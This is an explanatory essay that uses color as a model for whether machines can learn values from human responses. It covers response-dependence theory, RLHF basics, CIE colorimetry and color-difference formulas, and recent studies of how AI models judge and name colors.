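# Color and Other Response-Dependent Concepts as a Model for Learning Values

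## What does it mean for a concept to depend on human responses?

A concept is response-dependent if its meaning ties it to how certain people would respond to a thing under certain conditions. Red is the standard example. Roughly, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in ordinary daylight. Philosophers have given the same kind of account of tastes and smells, the funny and the nauseating, and the good and the right. The responses may be sensations, feelings, judgments or choices. The comparison between color and value now matters in practice because AI systems learn much of what they can do from records of human responses. If value depends on people roughly as color does, perhaps machines can learn both in roughly the same way.

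### Square and red

Anyone who doubts that a red, square floor tile is square can measure its sides and angles. If the measurements conflict with how the tile looks, people go by the measurements. The philosopher Crispin Wright, whose account is set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, says that for shape, "operational criteria dominate the visual". People learned from experience that looking and measuring usually agree, and nobody could work that out just by understanding the word "square".

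The concept of red depends on human responses. A spectrometer can measure how much light a tile reflects at each wavelength without relying on anyone's eyes. But to decide which measurements count as red, someone has to look, or use a table based on the judgments of people who did. And if the tile looked red to every attentive person with normal vision, in good daylight, year after year, it is hard to see what further discovery could show that it had been green all along.

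The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke gave this contrast its usual names. Primary qualities, such as solidity, shape, motion and number, belong to a body whether or not anyone perceives it. A grain of wheat can be divided again and again, and each part will still have some shape and size. Secondary qualities, such as color, taste and smell, are "powers to produce various sensations in us" (Locke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*). One of Locke's examples is a basin of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. Shape does not vary in this way, since a globe that feels round to one hand never feels square to the other.

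A power of this kind still belongs to the object. A red tile in a dark cellar has the surface that would make it look red if someone brought a lamp. David Hume sometimes overlooked this when he extended the comparison to morals in the eighteenth century. He likened vice and virtue to sounds, colors, heat and cold, and called them all perceptions in the mind rather than qualities in objects. Elsewhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he wrote of virtue as a power to produce love or pride, which is much closer to Locke's view. The second version is more promising for a theory of learning, because it leaves something about the action itself for a learner to get right or wrong.

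### The basic equation

The term "response-dependent" is recent. Mark Johnston introduced it in the symposium that Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) published as *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Johnston applied it to concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, concepts of human responses under specified conditions. As Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, explains, philosophers commonly follow Wright in writing the connection as a "basic equation":

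*x is F if and only if subjects S would respond with R to x under conditions C.*

For red, it becomes:

*x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal color vision under normal viewing conditions.*

"Normal conditions" covers both the circumstances and the kind of observer whose responses count. For color, Wright requires the surface to be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light typical of an unshaded outdoor spot at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must pay attention, have ordinary eyesight, think clearly, understand the color word, and have no doubt that all these conditions are met.

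A theory can fit the schema and still be absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which actions are wrong exactly when they would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker just after waking up. Serious theories disagree about whose responses count and which kinds of response count. Wright prefers judgments, partly because a feeling such as amusement already requires some grasp of what is funny. David Lewis objected that if valuing were merely a kind of believing, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a *favorable* attitude. This disagreement matters for machine learning because people can give a machine their judgments and choices far more easily than their feelings.

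A theorist has to describe the conditions C independently, rather than as "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Otherwise even circularity would count as response-dependent, because a shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circularity, in perfect conditions for detecting it, would believe it circular. That statement is true by construction, so it gives no reason to think that whether a shape is circular depends on anyone's responses.

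A second difficulty is that some things change when someone looks at them. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Good viewing requires light, but the chameleon turns green when the light comes on. By the basic equation it was never red in the dark, since it would not have looked red under normal conditions. Wright's repair puts the conditions first: *if* conditions C hold, *then* x is red if and only if S judges that x is red. But the repaired equation leaves open the color of everything that nobody is viewing under those conditions. Values may raise the same difficulty. For example, a person's contentment with a job might disappear under the careful reflection that a good judgment about it seems to require.

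The word "red" also appears on both sides of the equation, which would make a dictionary definition useless. Yates answers that a circular equation can still show how two concepts are related, as long as no one claims that it reduces one to the other. Philip Pettit adds, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the equation is for theorists to use. Ordinary speakers learn "red" from examples that other people point out, and they adjust when they disagree. This is much closer to how a machine learns than to how a student learns a definition.

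### Do responses determine the answer, or track it?

A basic equation can be true of square as well as red, since square things generally look square to normal people in good conditions, so something else has to separate the two. Wright finds it in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Socrates then asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them, and either answer is consistent with what the two have agreed.

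Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. Responses may *determine* what falls under a concept, as they do if things are red because suitable people would judge them red. Or they may *track* what already falls under it, as when people with decent eyesight can tell that a tile is square. Wright sets four conditions that an equation must meet before we may read it in the first way, and argues that red meets them and shape does not.

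If human responses determine which things are red, then a machine that perfectly predicted how suitable people respond under normal conditions would make no mistakes about which things are red. If responses only track a color that things have independently of them, everyone could be wrong about the same thing, and a machine that learned from their responses would make the same mistake. The training data would be identical in both cases, so it could not be used to determine which case the machine was in.

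Humor illustrates the first possibility. Wright (1995) argues in *Truth in Ethics* that it seems to make no sense to suppose that a situation is definitely funny if human beings could never, even in principle, recognize that it is. Wright thinks many people would say much the same of moral quality, that nothing has a moral quality that a careful and receptive moral thinker could not discover. Others would disagree. If moral truth depends on the will of God, or on effects on social utility that may be impossible for anyone to calculate, then it may well be beyond human discovery, and human responses are at best evidence of it.

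Theories of response-dependence also differ over whether the property itself depends on human responses or only the concept people use to think about it. A concept is distinct from the property it refers to. Being water and being H2O are one property, but a person can have the concept of water without knowing any chemistry. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) describes a theory of each kind. On the one Johnston explored, redness is a disposition to look red, so both the concept and the property depend on responses. On the one Pettit favors, "red" may name a physical property, such as a certain pattern of reflectance, and human responses explain only why the word came to name that property rather than another. Pettit's theory preserves the everyday thought that a thing looks red *because* it is red, which Johnston himself came to think the first theory puts at risk. On Pettit's theory,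 a machine that had found the right physical property would also no longer need to consult human responses.

### How a machine learns from human responses

The oldest way to give a machine values is to write rules for it, such as "do not lie". In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) contrasts this with two ways of learning from people.

The simpler of them uses labels. People mark thousands of examples ("red", "not red"; "a harm", "not a harm"), and a neural network produces an answer for each. The network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts these to bring its answers closer to the human ones. After enough rounds, the network can label examples that no person has marked. No one gives the network a definition of red, and usually no one can tell from the weights what rule it has learned.

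The other way uses comparisons or ratings, and goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system produces several outputs, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score that fits those preferences. In a common version, if outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that a person prefers A is

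1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two outputs have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either one, and if one leads by two points, the person has about an 88 percent chance of choosing it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. The first system then produces more outputs, the reward model scores them in place of people, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

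Machines also learn from responses that people never meant as lessons. A language model trains by predicting the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and people express such responses throughout that writing when they call a sunset red or a neighbor cruel.

Sharadin argues that learning from feedback produces a machine that people can teach to think whatever they like about morality, not one that can find out about morality for itself. He contrasts a device that weighs things with one that can acquire any opinion about what they weigh. But weight is a primary quality, so it doesn't depend on how people respond. If value were like red, we could measure it only by the responses of suitable people under suitable conditions, and learning from responses would be the right method. Sharadin's objection would still have some force, because the people who happen to be rating outputs may be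 unsuitable or working under unsuitable conditions.

### The argument

The comparison between color and value suggests an argument that machines can learn values:

1. Color depends on human responses.
2. Machines learn color from human responses and from the traces those responses leave.
3. Value depends on human responses in the same way.
4. So machines can learn value from human responses and their traces.

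Philosophers of perception debate the first premise, machine-learning researchers supply the evidence for the second, and moral philosophers debate the third. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has made a related argument using the example of human faces, which machines learned to produce without anyone writing down what a face looks like.

The conclusion requires the further assumption that color's dependence on responses has something to do with why machines can learn it. This is less obvious than it sounds, since a network can also learn "square" from labeled pictures, and being square doesn't depend on our responses. Dependence might add a guarantee that the right responses would reveal every fact about the subject. The phrase "in the same way" also needs support, because Wright could describe normal conditions for seeing color in a couple of sentences, but nobody has done that for judging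 a war or a marriage.

If the argument works, it eases a long-standing worry in AI safety that human values are too complex for anyone to convey to a machine. Sotala says in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values hampers the design of value-learning systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes how some researchers, recognizing how hard it is to state moral principles formally, have looked for technical approaches that avoid stating them at all. Color would be an encouraging precedent for them, because people routinely use examples to convey "red" to children and machines.

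### Three senses of "learnable"

How reassuring this is depends on what we mean by learning a value. In the weakest sense, a machine has learned a value when it can predict human judgments about it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, using a dataset of written scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic ethical judgments.

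Having the concept of cruelty takes more than matching human verdicts about it. A machine might match those verdicts on familiar cases by detecting something that usually accompanies cruelty, and then misjudge cases where only one of the two is present. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) similarly distinguish weak from strong value alignment, where the strong kind requires certain cognitive abilities, whether or not these resemble human ones.

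The third sense is being guided by the value. In the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues, Michael Smith discusses an example about etiquette from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man may know that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person, yet have no wish to answer it that way. Smith argues that moral judgment is more closely tied to motivation than etiquette is, but he thinks the example poses a considerable challenge.

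The argument from color could show that a machine can predict what people value, and even that it can grasp the concept of value, but still leave open whether the machine would act on that knowledge. Seeing that a tile is red does not commit anyone to doing anything about it, and a machine that sorts tiles correctly has learned all there is to learn about sorting them, whatever else it does.

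## How did human responses to color become a measurable standard?

Since 1931, color scientists have been able to calculate whether two lights will look the same to a typical person, without asking anyone to look. The calculation uses the standard observer, an averaged human eye described by three curves. W. D. Wright and J. Guild, working separately in and near London in the late 1920s, collected the human responses behind it. They asked people to adjust one patch of light until it matched another, rather than to say which things are red, and the answers to this narrow question were very stable.

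### The matching experiments

Wright's observers looked at a small square of light, about as wide as two fingernails at arm's length, divided into two equal rectangles. One rectangle showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of three fixed primary lights: red (650 nanometers), green (530) and blue (460). The amounts of the primaries were adjusted until the two rectangles looked alike. Wright recorded the three amounts and went on to the next wavelength.

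Often no mixture would match, because mixtures tend to look paler than light of a single wavelength. Experimenters then added one of the primaries to the *other* rectangle, which made that side paler too, and recorded the amount as a negative number. With this convention, as Brainard and Stockman explain in *Colorimetry*, a person with normal color vision can match any light with three primaries. Three are enough because daytime color vision depends on three kinds of cone, a type of receptor in the eye. Each cone in effect counts the photons it absorbs, so it responds in the same way to a dim light that it absorbs well and a bright light that it absorbs badly. A single kind of cone therefore can't distinguish colors, and people see color by comparing the counts from all three kinds.

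Wright tested ten observers and Guild tested seven. According to Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, Guild used colored filters instead of Wright's single-wavelength primaries and took measurements at only 36 wavelengths. But each man converted his own results to the same standard primaries, and after Wright published his, Guild saw that the two sets were almost identical.

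The agreement was partly due to Wright's choice of units. When his observers matched a standard white, the red share of the mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the green share from 0.32 to 0.54, because people have different amounts of yellow pigment in front of the central retina. Wright therefore set each observer's units by how that person matched one particular yellow and one particular blue-green, which left only slight differences between observers.

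Guild then averaged the two sets and smoothed the curves by hand on large charts. He and a colleague, T. Smith, later reported making further changes, partly because of a numerical error in one of Wright's figures. They never published the smoothed table. The data gave only the ratios of the primaries, so the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) calculated the absolute amounts from a 1924 curve of how bright each wavelength looks. That curve is much too low at the blue end.

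CIE defines the result as an "ideal observer", in the sense of an idealized one. Brainard and Stockman report considerable evidence that the 1931 curves differ from those of the average person. CIE has since recommended better curves, based largely on matches by 49 people, but many instruments and a great deal of old data still depend on the 1931 version. This history bears on the Euthyphro contrast because human responses determine which lights match, and the official standard only approximates those responses. When color scientists call the 1931 curves wrong at the blue end, they are comparing them with the matches people make.

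### From a spectrum to three numbers

Wright and Guild matched single wavelengths, but sunlight and lamplight contain many wavelengths. Color matches follow regularities called Grassmann's laws. If two lights match, they still match when both become twice as bright. If light A matches light B, and C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together. These laws hold well in experiments, so anyone who knows the matches for single wavelengths can add them to work out the match for any mixture.

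Let P(λ) be the power of a light at wavelength λ. The three numbers for that light are

X = ∫ P(λ) x̄(λ) dλ

Y = ∫ P(λ) ȳ(λ) dλ

Z = ∫ P(λ) z̄(λ) dλ

where x̄, ȳ and z̄ are the standard observer's three curves. Each integral multiplies the light's power at every wavelength by the height of one curve there and adds up the products. The curves are a mathematical conversion of the averaged ones, with three imaginary primaries in place of the real lights. CIE chose these primaries so that no curve would ever go below zero and so that Y would measure brightness. Two lights with the same X, Y and Z look the same to the standard observer, however different their spectra are.

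### A toy eye

Metamers are lights or surfaces that differ physically but look the same. A simple example of how they arise uses an eye that has three receptors, A, B and C, and divides the spectrum into only four bands. The table gives the sensitivity of each receptor and the power of two lights in each band.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
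| Receptor B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Receptor C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First light | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second light | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

For the first light, receptor A responds with 2×5 + 1×2 = 12, B with 2 + 12 + 3 = 17, and C with 6 + 6 = 12. For the second light, A responds with 4 + 8 = 12, B with 8 + 4 + 5 = 17, and C with 2 + 10 = 12. The eye cannot tell the two lights apart, although the second has four times as much power in band 2 and a third as much in band 3.

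The first light minus the second is (3, −6, 4, −2), and that difference produces zero response in all three receptors. So this eye also couldn't detect half of that difference, or a tenth, added to another light. Real eyes miss many more kinds of change. If we divide the visible spectrum into 31 bands, we can alter a light in 28 independent ways without changing the response of any of the three receptors.

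Nothing about light itself makes (3, −6, 4, −2) special. If receptor B were a little more sensitive in band 2, with sensitivities (0, 2, 2, 1), it would give 19 for the first light and 25 for the second. The two lights would no longer match, and other pairs would. A physicist can describe exactly which lights match only after learning the eye's sensitivities. Without them, the lights that count as the "same color" have no simple physical description and no apparent reason to be grouped together.

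Like the physicist, a machine that had only the spectra would have no reason to group these two lights. It would need either the curves or a sample of human matches. A small sample would be enough, because a few dozen well-chosen matches determine the curves, which predict all other matches.

### Measuring how different two colors look

X, Y and Z are a poor guide to how different two colors look. In 1942 David MacAdam had one observer make about 10,000 matches around 25 colors, and used them to draw an ellipse around each color whose points all looked equally different from the color at the center. If distances on a chart based on X, Y and Z matched perceived differences, these ellipses would all be circles of the same size. Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, notes that those in the green and blue regions could differ in size by a factor of at least ten.

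CIELAB, which CIE introduced in 1976, reduces the problem by taking cube roots. X, Y and Z are first divided by the values for a reference white (Xₙ, Yₙ, Zₙ). For all but very dark colors, the formulas are:

L* = 116 (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

a* = 500 [(X/Xₙ)^(1/3) − (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3)]

b* = 200 [(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − (Z/Zₙ)^(1/3)]

L* stands for lightness, a* runs roughly from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The difference between two colors is the straight-line distance between their positions. The formula is based on earlier ones fitted to the Munsell system, a collection of color samples spaced in steps that people judged to be equal.

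Distances in CIELAB still agreed poorly with people's judgments, and in 2001 CIE published a correction, ΔE00. ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022) is the current version of the standard. Under reference conditions the formula is

ΔE00 = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, vividness (or "chroma") and hue. The S terms scale these differences up or down, and R_T corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. For example, S_C is 1 + 0.045 times the average chroma of the two samples. At an average chroma of 60, S_C is 3.7, so a given difference in chroma counts about a quarter as much as it would between two near-grays. The 0.045 is there because it makes the formula agree better with what people said, not because it follows from a theory of light or of the retina.

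In *Oklch+*, Uchida (2026) counts about 17 such fitted numbers in ΔE00 and tests the formula on 3,813 pairs of colors from six experimental datasets. The test uses a score called STRESS, which is roughly the percentage mismatch between the color differences the formula calculates and those people reported. ΔE00 scores 29.13, where zero would be perfect agreement.

The formula seems to disagree with human judgments about as much as people disagree with each other. *A color-difference formula for evaluating color pairs with no separation* (Mirjalili et al., 2019) used the same measure on 19 observers, who differed from their own earlier ratings by an average of 17 and from one another by an average of 28. The comparison is rough because the samples were different.

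Adding fitted parameters does not necessarily improve a formula. *Helmlab* (Yıldız, 2026) reports one that scores 22.48 on the same 3,813 pairs, but on 82 pairs from another experiment it scores 35.9, worse than ΔE00's 32.6. Uchida counts 72 free parameters in that formula and suspects that it has fitted the quirks of its data. Uchida's own formula matches ΔE00's score on the main set with only three free parameters.

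The makers of these standards also had to decide which human judgments to fit their formulas to. Manufacturers mostly want to know whether a customer will accept a batch of cloth as close enough to the sample, and researchers have collected plenty of such judgments. According to Luo, CIE's formulas used only judgments of how different two samples *look*, because judgments of acceptability also reflect production costs and customers' opinions. So the standard left out the more evaluative response, even though industry cared about it most.

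### How far people differ

About 2 percent of men are dichromats, who have only two working kinds of cone, and about 6 percent are anomalous trichromats, who have three kinds, one of them shifted in sensitivity. Jameson (2005) gives these figures in *Culture and Cognition* and notes that color researchers normally exclude both groups from their experiments. Far fewer women are affected because the genes involved are on the X chromosome.

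A dichromat accepts every match that a person with normal vision accepts, and other matches too. In the toy eye, someone without receptor B could not distinguish the first light from (6, 0, 6, 3), though someone with every receptor could. Leaving dichromats out of the standard is easy to justify, because they miss differences that other people can demonstrate. Anomalous trichromats accept some matches that the majority rejects, and also reject some that the majority accepts. They often see fewer distinctions between reds and greens, but their matches don't count partly because anomalous trichromats are a minority.

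People with normal vision vary too. The yellow pigment in front of the central retina lets through nearly all the light at 460 nanometers in some people and only about 6 percent in others. The lens yellows with age. A common genetic variant shifts the sensitivity of one kind of cone by several nanometers. Brainard and Stockman nevertheless consider the standard calculations precise enough for most purposes.

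Agreement is weaker when people judge one color on its own. A "unique" hue is one that looks pure, such as a green with no trace of yellow or blue. Jameson cites work by Rolf Kuehni in which people with normal vision chose unique hues from the same colored samples, and their choices differed by up to 4 steps on a circle of 40 hues. A green that looks pure to one person can look slightly bluish to another, and no discrimination test shows that either of them sees badly.

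The best-known disagreement about color concerns a photograph of a dress that spread online in February 2015. When Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway asked 1,401 people about it, 57 percent described the dress as blue and black, 30 percent as white and gold, and 11 percent as blue and brown. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues about the lighting. People who take the dress to be in bluish shadow discount the blue and see white, while people who take the light to be yellowish see blue. The dress was blue and black, and people had little trouble seeing that in ordinary light. The basic equation handles the case well because it relies on what people see under normal conditions, which a badly lit photograph does not provide.

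Names for colors vary most of all. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay challenged the prevailing view that each culture divides the spectrum more or less arbitrarily. ISKO's *Colour classification in natural languages* describes how speakers looked at a chart of 320 colored chips, plus a column of grays, and picked the best example of each basic color word in their language. Berlin and Kay concluded that every language takes its basic terms from a set of about eleven, and that speakers of different languages largely agree on the best examples, though they draw the boundaries between colors in different places. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, for instance, have one word, *nol*, for the colors that English divides into green and blue.

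Berlin and Kay's original experiment covered only 20 languages. The later World Color Survey tested about 2,600 speakers of 110 unwritten languages. Kay and Terry Regier found in 2003 that the color categories in these languages cluster around certain points far more than chance would explain, and that the points tend to lie near the colors English speakers call red, yellow, green, blue and so on.

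Critics object that researchers using this method find Western color terms because they look for them. The color chips vary only in hue and lightness, whereas the words of the Hanunóo in the Philippines also distinguish wet from dry and lasting colors from faded ones. Jameson argues that if people with normal vision disagree about which green is pure, a shared set of pure colors cannot explain why languages name colors similarly. She also cites a study in which Indian and American observers divided up the colors similarly but chose different best examples. She proposes that languages become similar because their speakers face similar problems in communicating about color.

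On either account, both the clustering and the differences are real. An English speaker and a Berinmo speaker may agree perfectly about which lights match and still have no common answer to whether a leaf and the sky are the same color. The standard observer settles only which lights match. To answer the other question, a learner also needs to know how a particular community talks about color.

### Why color was easy to standardize

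Seventeen people were enough because matching involves only three dimensions and matches add. The number of possible lights is unlimited, but for matching, each can be described by three numbers, and the responses to single wavelengths determine the responses to all other lights. This holds only for matching. In *Colour within an internalist framework*, Mausfeld argues that three dimensions cannot capture how colors *look*, even for a patch on a plain background, and cites experiments on how the eye adapts to colored light. Color scientists got three dimensions partly because they asked a simple question, whether two lights match. Nobody has found a comparable rule for moral judgments that would let us add up verdicts on the parts of a complicated situation to get a verdict on the whole.

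It also helped that color matches are quick to make and easy to repeat. An observer can make hundreds in a few sessions, has nothing to gain from any particular answer, and can return to the same lights the next day. MacAdam's observer repeated each series of matches 50 times. Repetition lets researchers distinguish a person's momentary slips from lasting differences between people, which they could not do with a single answer about a once-in-a-lifetime decision.

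Most people also make nearly the same matches, and their differences mostly have known causes in the lens, the pigments and the cones. Researchers can therefore average the matches without worrying that they are combining two incompatible views. If half of Wright's observers had consistently matched yellow with a mixture that the other half saw as blue, the average would not have described either group.

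Finally, the conditions can be specified physically. ISO/CIE requires a source that simulates standard daylight for ΔE00, at 1,000 lux, and a uniform gray background. The two samples must touch along one edge and together fill more than 4 degrees of the visual field. Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments*, cite a study in which samples separated by a hairline looked 8 percent more different than samples three inches apart. They object that a fixed formula cannot adapt to such changes. But anyone with a ruler and a light meter can check whether the conditions hold. The only requirement for the person is normal color vision, which takes a few minutes to test with a book of dotted plates, so we can decide whose answers count without knowing what color the samples really are.

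## How well do machines learn color, taste, smell and humor?

AI models rate how different two colors look much as people do, and most of them name a typical red or yellow correctly nearly every time. They do worse on colors between the common names, and even worse on taste and the timbre of musical instruments. They also have an advantage with color because the training data already reflects a good deal of human vision through cameras, screens and written language.

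### What is already in a pixel

A digital image stores three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue, usually in a format called sRGB. It uses three because the eye has three kinds of cone. Camera makers choose color filters so that the camera's readings roughly follow the eye's, and screens mix three primary lights, much as Wright's apparatus did.

A camera built for the toy eye described earlier would record the same three numbers for the two lights that match for that eye. A network trained on the camera's photographs could not tell the lights apart, so it would not have to learn that they match. Engineers with a copy of the standard observer have already grouped the lights for the network, which a physicist with only the spectra could not do. Bees see ultraviolet, so a camera built for bees would give the network different matches.

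sRGB also spaces its numbers to suit human vision. It normally has 256 levels for each primary and uses more of them for dark tones, where people notice smaller changes in the amount of light. Photographers adjust their pictures until they look right, and other people write captions containing color words. Even the data for a model trained only on text includes colors as hexadecimal codes in web page code, such as #FF0000 for pure red.

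A model still has to learn how large a color difference looks to people, where one color name ends and the next begins, and which colors go with which things.

### Telling colors apart

The closest parallel to the experiments behind ΔE00, the formula fitted to people's color judgments, is *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception*. It studied Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which take in images and text and answer in text. In over 68,000 trials, the models had to find the odd color out, say whether two colors were the same, or match colors within a set of three. For both models and all three tasks, ΔE00 predicted performance better than distance in sRGB, in linear RGB (which is proportional to physical light) or in X, Y and Z. A model that simply compared pixel values would instead find two colors easier to tell apart the further apart their sRGB values were. With lightness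 fixed, nothing else about a pair of colors helped to predict the answers once ΔE00 was known, but the models departed from the formula in systematic ways when lightness varied.

The study also examined Qwen's first step, which cuts an image into small patches and turns each into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Distance in sRGB accounted for 97 percent of the variation in distance between these embeddings (R² = 0.97), while ΔE00 accounted for only 46 percent. The human-like spacing must therefore arise in later layers. This is good evidence that the model learned something about human color vision that was not already in the pixel values.

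The study concludes that the models inherited the color space of the people who produced the training data. That is plausible, but the reported comparisons do not isolate the cause. Some colors are much more common in the world than others, and a network that adapted to those frequencies might arrive at a similar spacing of colors without human help. Testing this would require training the same network on images that nobody had composed, edited or captioned.

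Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* They tested 50 encoders, the parts of AI systems that turn images into embeddings. For each of 18 reference colors, they used the color-difference formula ΔE00 to define the region of colors that people cannot distinguish from it. They sampled 250 colors inside that region and 250 just outside, then compared the 250 colors whose embeddings were closest to the reference color's with the 250 inside the region. The score is the number of colors in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The best encoder scored about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match.

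But this score is hard to interpret. If an encoder picked 250 of the 500 colors at random, about 125 would fall inside the human region, and the score would be 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 did. So the best encoder did worse than chance, although the study's maps show that several encoders' regions extend in roughly the same directions as people's. Either the procedure differed from the description or something odd is happening. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the score is weak evidence in either direction.

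Both studies could be right. One tested the answers of complete systems and the other tested encoders alone, and an encoder can contain information about color that simple distances between its embeddings do not show.

Other studies of encoders disagree about which kind of training gives the most human-like result. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarizes work by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgments of 93 colors. Only the CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, agreed with people in detail. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) instead compared eleven encoders with 86 overlapping color categories, which were fitted to a survey of 2,496 people and allow a color to be partly red and partly gray. The two best encoders had learned only to fill in missing parts of images, without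 captions or labels. They reached a correlation of 0.67 with the human categories, while the best of the other nine reached 0.58.

A network can acquire fairly human color categories without words. Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and some on images and language. They found that language added no new categories, but stabilized and sharpened ones that the image-only networks already had in weaker form. This counts against the idea that machines learn color mainly from labels. It does not show that they learn color without human influence, since the networks were trained on ordinary digital images.

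### Naming colors

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, repeated Berlin and Kay's experiment with six small open models. On 111 chips whose names people agree on most, the models were right 83 to 100 percent of the time. On the full set of 330 chips, they were right 64 to 83 percent of the time, judged against two mathematical models of human naming. The researchers then showed the models 957 colors, 100 times each, and let them answer freely. The 21 names that every model used made up 68 percent of the answers. Some models were far more consistent than others. GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one color all 100 times the color was shown, while Qwen2.5 had only two. The models shared 22 color names in Chinese but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of training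 data.

Berlin and Kay found that speakers of different languages also agree more on typical colors than on the boundaries between colors, so a machine's errors near a boundary are partly errors about something people disagree on.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked 103 English speakers and OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the 330 color chips, choosing from 15 words. They compared the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers, who themselves scored only about 0.74 against people in an earlier laboratory study. So more than half of GPT-4's shortfall from a perfect score matches disagreement also found between people. The rest includes oddities such as GPT-4's overuse of "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 chips, compared with 15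 for people. When asked in Russian, GPT-4 moved its color boundaries and, like Russian speakers, separated lighter from darker blues, although the color codes were the same.

It would be natural to suspect that a model which names colors well is only copying English usage. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, tested this with words that do not exist. Their starting point is a theory on which a good set of color words strikes a balance between simplicity and precision. It minimizes

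I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where U is the actual color, M is the speaker's slightly blurred impression of it, and W is the word. I stands for the amount of information that one carries about the other. The first term measures how complicated the vocabulary is, and the second how much a word tells the listener about the color. A language with a single color word scores zero on both. One with a separate word for every shade is precise but very complicated. The number β sets how much precision is worth, and human languages lie close to the best balance available.

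Imel and Zaslavsky began by assigning a few nonsense words to the 330 colors at random. A model saw a small sample of these labels and then named all 330 colors itself. The next round began with a sample of the model's labels, and so on. Over the rounds, the vocabularies of both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 moved closer to the best balance and became more like those of real languages, as people's had in an earlier experiment. The nonsense words had no existing boundaries for the models to copy, but the models still had everything else they had learned about color. And since the theory measures blur in CIELAB, an "efficient" vocabulary is one that suits human eyes. The experiment shows that the models group colors by human similarity even without familiar words to guide them.

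### Which color is justice?

People also link colors fairly consistently to words for things that have no color. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to rate such links. In an earlier version of the paper (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024), 720 people rated how strongly 71 colors went with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colors' hexadecimal codes, without seeing the colors. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's. When the researchers split the people into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

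Scores for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 did best on concepts that people associate strongly with a few colors, and worst on those they associate weakly with many colors. Once the researchers accounted for this, a concept's abstractness made no clear difference. People also agreed less with each other about concepts weakly associated with many colors, but the pattern was weaker than for GPT-4 (a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.57). In the 2026 version, the researchers used the model's ratings to choose colors for charts. Readers understood these charts, in some cases better than charts with colors chosen from human ratings.

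A larger test was based on the board game Hues and Cues, in which players use words to point to one of 480 colored squares. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) gave 100 words to 325 people and 162 CLIP-type models. A model failed on a word if it chose a square outside the range of nearly all human answers. For plants, one family of models failed only 3 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for individual people. Models did worse on subjective words and on popular culture, where people's own failure rate rose to 20 percent. They did worse even though the test accepts a wider range of squares for words on which people's answers vary more.

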